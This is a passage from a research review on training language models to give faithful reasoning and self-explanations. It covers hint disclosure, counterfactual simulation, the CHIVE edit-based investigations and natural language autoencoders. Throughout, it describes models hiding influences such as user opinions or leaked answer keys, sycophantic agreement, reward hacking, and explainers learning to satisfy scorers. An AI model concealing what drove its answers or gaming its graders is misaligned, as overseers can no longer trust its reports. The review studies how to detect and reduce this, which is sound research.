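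These papers define faithfulness differently, so they contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. A model can depend heavily on its written steps and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer. The within-model comparisons are better evidence of training's effect, and they give no reason to expect that rewarding correct answers will produce faithful reasoning.

### Grading the steps instead of the answer

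A developer can also reward each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Feedback on answers was enough to keep the rate of wrong answers low and needed fewer labels, but feedback on steps, or something that approximates it, helped to reduce mistakes in the reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues extended this work in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. To save effort, they prioritised solutions that looked convincing but were wrong. They then trained a scoring model on these marks. According to Young's summary, supervising steps worked better than supervising outcomes.

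Human marks are expensive, so many later methods estimate them from answers. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the score is 0.75. This method returns to optimising predictions, because the score depends on later answers and not on what the step states. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that a completion can reach the right answer through invalid steps, and that the estimates are least accurate for the earliest steps.

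Work on mathematical proofs has since moved towards models that grade a whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), one model learns to find errors in proofs. This verifier can report errors that aren't there, so a second check, *meta-verification*, tests whether they are real. A proof generator then learns to find and fix problems in its own proof before it finishes. As its proofs become harder to check, the system spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new training labels, with no further human annotation. This removes much of the annotation work that held back step grading.

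A verified proof may still not be a faithful explanation. Reasoning is *valid* if its steps support its conclusion. If a model remembers the answer to a problem and then writes a sound derivation that played no part in finding it, the derivation is valid but unfaithful. "The user thinks the answer is A, so I will answer A" could be entirely faithful, but it is a bad argument. Validity may be enough for a mathematician, who can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but someone who wants to know whether the model would give another user the same answer needs faithfulness.

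The literature doesn't always distinguish correct reasoning from reasoning that reveals how a model reached its answer. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards individual steps and reports a sustained rise in "faithful" steps, which standard answer-based methods did not produce. On two mathematics benchmarks, it measured faithfulness by having a language model compare each sentence with a correct solution. This tests whether the steps are right but provides little evidence about what produced the answer.

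*Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains a model that searches for documents before answering. Besides rewarding correct answers, it rewards reasoning that agrees with the documents and answers that agree with the reasoning. Using these added rewards from the start slightly reduced task performance, so the final method first rewards only correct answers, then gradually raises the weight of the other rewards. Developers could try the same schedule with other rewards for reasoning.

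### Rewarding reasoning that lets another model predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning for counterfactual simulatability. The model answers a question, and a second language model, the *simulator*, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer. The simulator then predicts how the first model will answer a changed version of the question. If the prediction matches the first model's own answer to the changed question, the reasoning counts as faithful, so no one has to write a reference explanation.

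In one setting, the original question contains a hint and the changed version leaves it out. Good reasoning mentions the hint if it changed the answer, and doesn't attribute the answer to the hint otherwise. The model can keep following hints without losing reward, as long as its reasoning makes this predictable.

Training proceeds in rounds. Where the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the influence of the hint openly, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. The successful reasoning becomes a positive example $(c^{+}, \hat{y}^{+})$ and the failed reasoning a negative one $(c^{-}, \hat{y}^{-})$. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the loss is

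$$L = -R\,\log p(c^{+}, \hat{y}^{+} \mid x) - 0.4\,R\,\log\left(1 - p(c^{-}, \hat{y}^{-} \mid x)\right).$$

The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning made the simulator's prediction better or worse than one made from the answer alone. Hase and Potts also mix in the model's existing answers to the changed questions to keep its behaviour stable, and they measure that behaviour again in every round. This reduces the problem of stale references.

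For hints, the simulator's score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it recognises and the share of uninfluenced answers it leaves alone. A simulator that attributed every answer to the hint would therefore score zero. The reported gain is 35 points. Across four datasets, the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 31 to 48 points. On sentence pairs of the kind used in *e-SNLI*, the simulator recognised 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

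In one example of how training changed the reasoning, a user describes eating the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they don't think it was wrong. The model agrees both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning mentions the user's opinion but never as an influence on the answer, and justifies the answer by calling the act minor. After training, the reasoning starts with an argument that the act was wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

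Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective. For Qwen3-235B, the trained model beat the best of several prompts by 25 points, even though one of those prompts described the test in detail. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same simulator. It reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On kinds of hint absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

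The gains were far smaller on general questions. For these, a language model created the changed inputs by writing related questions, such as one asking for the least where the original asked for the most. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, with no added help from the reasoning. A fifth dataset, MMLU, showed no improvement. Hase and Potts suggest that the method suits questions about specific facts less well than questions that apply a general procedure.

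Training on hints did not help with general questions either, and it barely helped with hints against an option, such as a code comment marking one as incorrect. The score for those hints rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for hints in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. The models therefore seem to learn to disclose particular kinds of influence. A developer who cares about one kind should include it in training rather than rely on transfer from another.

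### A reward for mentioning what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or a biasing phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The explanation should mention the insertion if and only if it changed the answer.

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
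|---|---|---|
| The insertion changed the answer | reward 1 | reward 0 |
| The insertion made no difference | reward 0 | reward 1 |

In one of their examples, a model reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and is asked why Jordan did this. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the sentence reads "Jordan secretly stayed late". The word "secretly" changed the answer, so an explanation should mention it.

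The model generates 16 explanations of the new answer. If 4 of them mention "secretly", those 4 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used for natural language autoencoders, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.43} \approx 1.7, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.43} \approx -0.6.$$

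Training makes explanations with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If "secretly" had made no difference, the 12 explanations that leave it out would get about +0.6 and the 4 that mention it about −1.7. Whether an explanation is right therefore depends on how the model it describes behaves.

Cheah and colleagues measure the result over a whole dataset by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets a correlation of zero. They balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. With that balance, if wrongly mentioning an insertion is as common as wrongly omitting one, a correlation of 0.664 means that explanations correctly mention or omit the insertion in about 83% of cases.

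Before training, correlations were near zero. For inserted words, training raised them to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For biasing phrases, such as a teacher's supposed opinion, Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607, and up to 0.691 on datasets absent from training. These last three figures need checking because the paper gives exactly the same numbers for a different experiment, in which supervised models only answered "yes" or "no" about whether the phrase had changed their answer. Two separate tests are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set may be a copying error.

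The supervised models learned to detect which inserted words mattered, but when asked for an explanation they often wrote that the word had no effect. Training a model to answer a question about its behaviour may therefore leave its free-text explanations unchanged. This doesn't conflict with the success of supervised training in Hase and Potts's experiments, because the training examples there were full chains of thought that disclosed the hint.

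Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. The explanations copied no more of the prompt than before, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter text is less likely to mention something irrelevant by accident, but it may omit context that a reader needs. The mention detector searches for forms of the inserted word, so it would miss a paraphrase.

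A more serious limitation is that the team took the labels marking which insertions mattered from the original model and did not update them during training. The correlation may have risen partly because the model's answers moved towards the old labels, and they did not measure how much the answers changed. Transfer between the two types of insertion was also weak. Llama reached 0.178 on biasing phrases after training only on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such effect.

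### Between the two routes

These methods combine parts of optimising predictions and optimising explanations directly. The simulator's score is a prediction loss because it depends only on whether a second model predicts the right behaviour. But once the model has rewritten its reasoning, Hase and Potts use the new text as a reference and train on it word by word. Cheah and colleagues score the explanation against a measured fact, as with the measured references discussed earlier, but check only one detail and don't constrain the wording.

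The idea has several forerunners. In *learning by self-explaining*, a second network is given an image classifier's task along with the classifier's explanations, and the result feeds back into the classifier's training. Explanation-quality regularisers add a penalty to the label loss when a simple explanation poorly approximates the model's behaviour near an input. Hase and colleagues trained explanations for simulatability in 2020, before current chain-of-thought models existed.

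Scoring a model's visible reasoning during training can make that reasoning less informative, because training favours any text that satisfies the scorer, whether or not it reports what influenced the answer. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides the reasoning from automated graders. Rewarding disclosure requires showing the reasoning to the scorer, so its value depends on how hard the scorer is to satisfy without real disclosure. The explainer can learn which phrases the simulator responds to, as it can with any frozen reader.

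### Does improving one measure improve the others?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding one measure of faithfulness also improves the others. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The study is also a chapter of Sun's thesis.

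Four of their measures change the reasoning and record how much the probability of the original answer drops. *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short, *adding a mistake* puts an error into one step, and *filler* replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols. For these three, a large drop suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. *Paraphrasing* rewords part of the reasoning without changing its meaning, so the ideal change is zero.

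A fifth measure changes the model instead, making it unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. The sixth compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the reasoning, but it was too slow to use for training.

For each question, the team sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one measure, and kept the best and the worst. They either fine-tuned the model on the best one or used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model to favour the best over the worst. The average improvement was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with fine-tuning, so examples of bad reasoning seem to help. The table shows DPO results for Llama-3.1-8B on elementary science questions.

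| Measure used for training | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on filler improved early answering more than training on early answering itself did. Training on added mistakes doubled the score on that measure but made paraphrasing worse. Across all models and both training methods, training on one of these four measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Random changes would produce about 36 improvements in 72 cases, so transfer is real but unreliable. Training on added mistakes made paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases.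 Some conflict between these two is not surprising, because the added-mistakes measure rewards answers that change when the reasoning changes, while the paraphrasing measure rewards answers that stay the same.

The unlearning measure was the most dependable target. Training on it improved the measures that don't involve unlearning in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions, though the logic count leaves out one model's fine-tuning run. Training on one of the four measures in the table also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, but by very different amounts. On the science questions, training on filler produced about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly, while training on added mistakes produced much less.

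All six measures are proxies for faithfulness, so they could agree because they share a weakness. Sun and colleagues left out hint disclosure because its scores depend on how the judge recognises an acknowledgement. Their results don't show whether training a model to disclose hints would improve its scores on the other measures, or whether training a model on unlearning would make it disclose more hints.

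They also added together the weight changes from separate training runs to combine the models' strengths. Merging the early-answering and filler models raised the early-answering score, a measure of faithfulness, from 0.121 for the original model to 0.376, far above what either model had reached alone. But faithfulness got worse on the paraphrasing measure, where the score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from its ideal of zero.

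## Combining the two routes and comparing them on the same data

The experiments described so far used different models, data and tests, so they are weak evidence about whether a prediction or a written explanation makes the better training target. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on each target, using a single set of investigations. Other researchers have run the two kinds of training one after the other, and their results depend heavily on what the models learned in the first stage.

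### Investigating a behaviour by editing the prompt

The CHIVE pipeline (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. The error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 20% with "range" and "offset". With the rest of the script removed, the error rate was still 93%, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

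An investigation has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question never changes afterwards.
3. The investigator edits the prompt 10 to 15 times. After each edit the target answers again, and another model applies the fixed question to every response.
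4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline discards investigations with low scores.

Each investigation produces a written explanation and up to four *counterfactual claims*. A claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces the number of labels that are wrong by chance. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

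The claims deserve more trust than the explanations, because a measured rate is valid even if the investigator misunderstood the behaviour, and anyone can repeat the edit. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations, which are interpretations of the measurements, to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

The pipeline can also expose unfaithful reasoning that nobody planted. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

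### One set of investigations, two training targets

For training, the model receives one of its own conversations and a follow-up question about it. With the *prediction target*, the question is whether a claim is true, and the reference answer is "Yes" or "No". With the *explanation target*, the question is why the model behaved as it did. The reference is a structured report of the likely causes, the experiments behind them and the hypotheses that failed. (A one-paragraph version worked about as well.)

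The experiment uses supervised fine-tuning to compare two targets, a prediction that someone can check and a text that the investigator wrote. It doesn't compare the two routes in their pure forms, because nothing in it uses an explanation to make a prediction.

Opus investigated Qwen3-8B. The other target, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, investigated itself, because a model taught by a stronger investigator might improve only by copying it. The small model had 36,824 prediction examples and 21,780 explanation examples, and the large one had 40,368 and 33,922. To save money, these investigations used 10 responses per prompt and five to eight edits. The 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B still cost about $26,000 in calls to Opus.

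Prediction training worked on new investigations, both from the same collection of conversations and from PETRI, a tool that steers models through risky scenarios. On every set, the trained models' AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for the chest X-ray classifiers) was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider. These sets contained only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause. Without that filter, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 for the small model and 0.033 for the large one, mostly on behaviours with vague causes.

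To test explanation training, Karvonen and colleagues had five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, judge claims from the conversation alone and then with the model's explanation added. Before training, the explanations made no difference. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and misled the strongest. The trained model's explanations contained confident, specific statements about which edits would matter, and these were often wrong. Strong simulators already predict well from the conversation, so they gain less from good explanations than weak simulators do and are hurt more by bad ones.

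Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this test understates what the models learned, because an explanation may be right without addressing the edit in the claim, and a weak simulator may fail to use it. They also had a language model judge the explanations directly, but its judgements were unreliable because explanations often name something close to the true cause. For behaviours with a single clear trigger, they checked only whether the explanation mentioned that trigger, and by this measure every model trained on explanations improved. They call this evidence preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training texts and the answers to the test.

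Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations do help observers. They studied decisions about structured cases, such as patients who differ only in age, where a decision has few possible causes. CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in long conversations, which may be much harder to explain.

### Opposite rankings for a small and a large model

Neither kind of training used planted hints, so hints are a useful test of both. In one version, a user describes a moral dispute from Reddit and adds an opinion about who was wrong. The model agrees with the user in every test case, but in half of them it would have given a different verdict without the opinion.

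The models trained on predictions had to say whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. Those trained on explanations had to explain the verdict, and a judge checked whether they attributed it to the opinion. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of influenced verdicts that a model recognises and the share of uninfluenced verdicts that it leaves alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positive rate} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}.$$

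A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The last column follows from the rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

| Model | Training target | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | prediction | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | explanation | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | prediction | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | explanation | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

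For the small model, prediction training was far better. Before explanation training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in about 1% of cases. Afterwards it mentioned the opinion much more often, but almost as often when the opinion had made no difference as when it had. The training texts always name some feature of the prompt as the cause, and a model that has learned to do this will usually name the hint when a short prompt contains one conspicuous hint.

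The order reverses for the large model because of its threshold for answering "yes". Before training, it never answered "yes" on this test, and training made it only slightly more likely to. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.4 when the opinion mattered and 0.1 when it didn't, it would separate the two kinds of case perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, but it would still answer "no" every time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The real model's ranking was not perfect, but Karvonen and colleagues note that its accuracy was well below what its AUROC would allow. The 0.555 therefore reflects how rarely the model answers "yes" as much as how well it can tell when the opinion affected its behaviour. A developer with some labelled cases could lower the threshold.

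On exam questions with hints, the large model scored about the same with either target (0.72 for prediction and 0.705 for explanation), but the small model again did better with prediction (0.65 against 0.505). On the open question about the moral disputes, even Opus 4.8 scored exactly 0.5, because it attributed every verdict to the user's opinion.

Prediction training had an advantage in all these tests because the test questions had the same format as its training questions. The models trained on explanations had learned from long conversations with several possible causes, but were tested on short prompts with one. They also had fewer training examples, though they trained on them three times instead of once. The results favour prediction as a training signal, but a yes-or-no answer is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause, while an open explanation can name one that nobody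 thought of.

### Three ways of reading activations that gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims to test explanations of activations. A predictor model read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The table gives AUROC for claims about Gemma-3-27B.

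| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and after another model had optimised each tool's prompts overnight.

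The tools did change Opus's answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy changed little. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

In one failure, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

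Most earlier tests in which these tools worked well used models with a planted secret. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the conversation. But when the cause is an ordinary phrase in the prompt, a description that mentions it adds nothing to what a reader can already see.

The study also weakens the case for using NLAs to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours from the original NLA paper and described them, but not what caused them, to two older Claude models. In at least 60% of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had revealed, including the mistranslated training data behind the unexpected Russian answers. An NLA can still help an auditor who has thousands of conversations to scan and doesn't yet know which behaviour needs explaining.

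### Another model can learn the same predictions

Qwen3-8B might have learned to predict its behaviour by using its own internal state, or by learning from examples how it tends to behave. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

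Li and colleagues had found privileged access with the same pair of models, on questions about hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it needs more data to appear when the behaviours are varied. A model may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which is quick for one kind of hint but slow for thousands of unrelated behaviours. If so, both models may still have been learning this when training ended.

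The last part of the study concerns drift, which can make the labels out of date. In a further run with Qwen3-8B, the team added a penalty for any change in the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary conversations, and applied it to only 1% of the training examples. The remaining change was about as small as the change caused by storing the model's weights at lower precision. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which ordinary fine-tuning had damaged.

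The penalty did not improve the predictions, which were tested against labels from the original model. A model that has learned about the original from examples, as an outsider would, can score well on those labels even after its own behaviour has drifted. The penalty's benefit is that the predictions still describe the model that makes them. Developers could therefore add this training at the end, without changing how the model behaves for users or measuring every label again.

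### Starting an autoencoder from false descriptions

CHIVE trains separate models on its two targets. NLAs combine the two routes in sequence, first with a warm start on guessed explanations and then with reinforcement learning on reconstruction. In a study that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner changed only the guesses to see whether reinforcement learning would correct a bad warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and a fifth of its training documents.

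They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every reference explanation. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reconstruction training removed it completely within 100 steps, or about 12% of the run. A constant sentence gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and uses up part of a limited length.

Next they had Claude work a love of Carthage into every explanation, so that dropping a single sentence wouldn't remove it. One explanation compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any sign of affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

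The third test used references that were false but related to the text. For example, one text advertised a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, and Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another model then judged whether the claims in the trained NLA's descriptions were true of the text. The study calls such true claims *plausible*. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is the measure of reconstruction used earlier.

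| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements ended with almost the same reconstruction score as the other NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The problem could not be detected from that score alone. It would also have been hard to detect from the explanation loss, since the verbalizer's loss was only slightly higher on the false references than on the ordinary ones (1.43 against 1.39).

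Reconstruction training also made the ordinary NLA's explanations less truthful, cutting their plausible claims by nearly two-thirds. The training removes statements that don't help reconstruction, like the praise of Carthage, but a false statement can help if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn, as in the earlier example of swapping two films' explanations.

A more ordinary possibility is that a few true details accounted for most of the reconstruction, so the rest of a description could be almost anything. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers this last word, contributes by far the most to reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

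These results come from one small, rather old model, and the drop to 7.6% may not happen in larger ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were true, even though its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the small NLAs. A higher reconstruction score therefore doesn't reliably mean that one NLA's claims are more accurate than another's.

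### Learning to admit a shortcut before learning to use it

Training on correct answers rewards a chain of thought equally whether it admits or hides using a leaked answer key. To encourage models to admit such influences, *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduces *verbalization fine-tuning*. Before the training on correct answers, this method trains a model on reasoning that acknowledges the influence of cues in the prompt on the answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.

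The second stage was reinforcement learning. The team used cues that had not appeared in the first stage and that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the model for giving those answers. The reward therefore encouraged the model to follow the cues but gave it no incentive to mention them.

According to Siegel and Turpin, standard models usually left the shortcut out of their reasoning and wrote arguments for the wrong answer, while models with the earlier training almost always mentioned it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025) reports that transparency rose from 11% to 94%. The method makes the shortcut visible to anyone who reads the reasoning, but it doesn't aim to stop a model from using it.

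A simplified model suggests why the starting habit could matter so much. Suppose a model chooses among a few complete responses, and training adjusts a separate score $\theta_i$ for each, where a higher score makes that response more likely. If response $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

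Suppose a model has probability 0.3 of giving a response that follows the cue and admits it, and probability 0.1 of giving one that follows the cue and hides it. Both responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, so $\bar{r} = 0.4$. The gradient is 0.18 for the honest response and 0.06 for the other, so training widens the gap between them. If the probabilities were swapped, training would widen the gap in favour of hiding. This is only an illustration, because real networks share parameters between responses, but it shows how equal rewards for two behaviours can still amplify whichever is more common at the start.

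Both stages used planted hints as cues, although the particular hints differed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that earlier training of this kind had transferred only narrowly, such as from one hint format to another. A model that admits to following a professor's opinion might not admit to exploiting a flaw in a coding test.

### Using a trained verbalizer to answer questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the direct route last. They took verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 from four points in NLA training and fine-tuned each as an activation oracle on questions with known answers.

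All four verbalizers did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning. But more reconstruction training did not steadily improve the answers, and the verbalizer that had completed only the warm start sometimes beat those also trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the supervised warm start.

A first stage that needed fewer resources often worked about as well. In it, the model learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text just before an activation. But too much of this training caused models to ignore the question on a test about hints. After two or three million such examples, they tried to reproduce the text instead.

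The comparisons are rough, since rewording a question could raise or lower a score by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. For example, when asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one gave an explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an activation oracle.

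### The order of stages and the penalty for drift

A second stage reliably corrects only the errors that its own loss penalises. Reconstruction training removed the sentence about Carthage because it took up space, but left false claims in place because they did not interfere with rebuilding the activation. Rewarding answers left the admissions in place for a similar reason. If the later loss does not penalise errors in something, such as truth or candour, a developer has to get it right before that stage starts or add a further stage that rewards it.

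Grading claims for truth only at the end of training can work. Bazzani and Mossing did this in the last 50 steps of training an NLA, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the experimenters had inserted into the activations. Nobody has tested whether such a short stage could fix an NLA that started from false descriptions.

Šekrst and Geld attribute the fluent English of an NLA's descriptions to the combination of its warm start and its penalty for drift. But if the warm start used false statements, the same penalty would hold the verbalizer close to fluent falsehoods. A stronger penalty makes sense only if the developer has already checked the descriptions for truth.

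When a model learns to explain itself, the penalty keeps its ordinary behaviour close to that of the model developers intend to release. Karvonen and colleagues' result suggests that this can have little downside, but it is not enough to make explanations accurate. Guo and colleagues deliberately made varying shares of the references wrong. The model's behaviour stayed about equally close to the original at every share, but too many wrong references ruined its explanations. They conclude that agreement between the references and the model's current behaviour matters more than closeness to the original model. Developers who use such a penalty therefore still have to re-measure some of the references during training, and replace them if too many no longer match the model's behaviour.

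## Checking the explainer after an update

After updating an explainer, a developer can run five checks that compare the new version with the old one. No single check is enough, because training that improves one measure of faithfulness doesn't reliably improve the others. The first check is the broadest and tests whether the explanations help observers predict the model. The other four test for ways a good result could be misleading. All five require inputs that the explainer has not trained on, and preferably observers it has not trained with.

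### Predicting with and without the explanation

The first check scores counterfactual simulatability. An observer predicts the model's answers to changed inputs, first without the explanation and then with it. Chen and colleagues score generality as well as precision in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

Let $C$ be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. Write $h(x')$ for the implied answer to a changed input $x'$, $M(x')$ for the model's real answer, and $s$ for a measure of how similar two inputs are. Then

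$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = M(x')\right], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } s(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C.$$

Suppose a language model writes ten changed questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the model being explained gives the implied answer to five. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and the other four questions don't count. An explanation could have high precision by applying only to questions almost identical to the original, so the paper also scores generality. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions.

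People use their own background knowledge to judge what an explanation implies. Someone who knows that pigs are omnivores will take "Omnivores can use chopsticks" to imply "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but it would still lose precision. Annotators agreed with each other only moderately on factual questions (a kappa of 0.504, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4 agreed with them about as well, at 0.486, so a developer can use a language model to run the test at scale.

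Chen and colleagues also checked that the test can detect bad explanations. On questions the models normally got right, the researchers made them justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A developer could include a few such explanations in every run, because a test that can't detect them won't detect anything subtler.

Precision has no baseline without the explanation, so Mayne and colleagues use the *normalised simulatability gain*,

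$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, for an NSG of 0.3. The 11% to 37% of errors that explanations eliminated in their study correspond to gains of only 3.8 to 10.8 points in accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar two-step test with both people and language models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive too.

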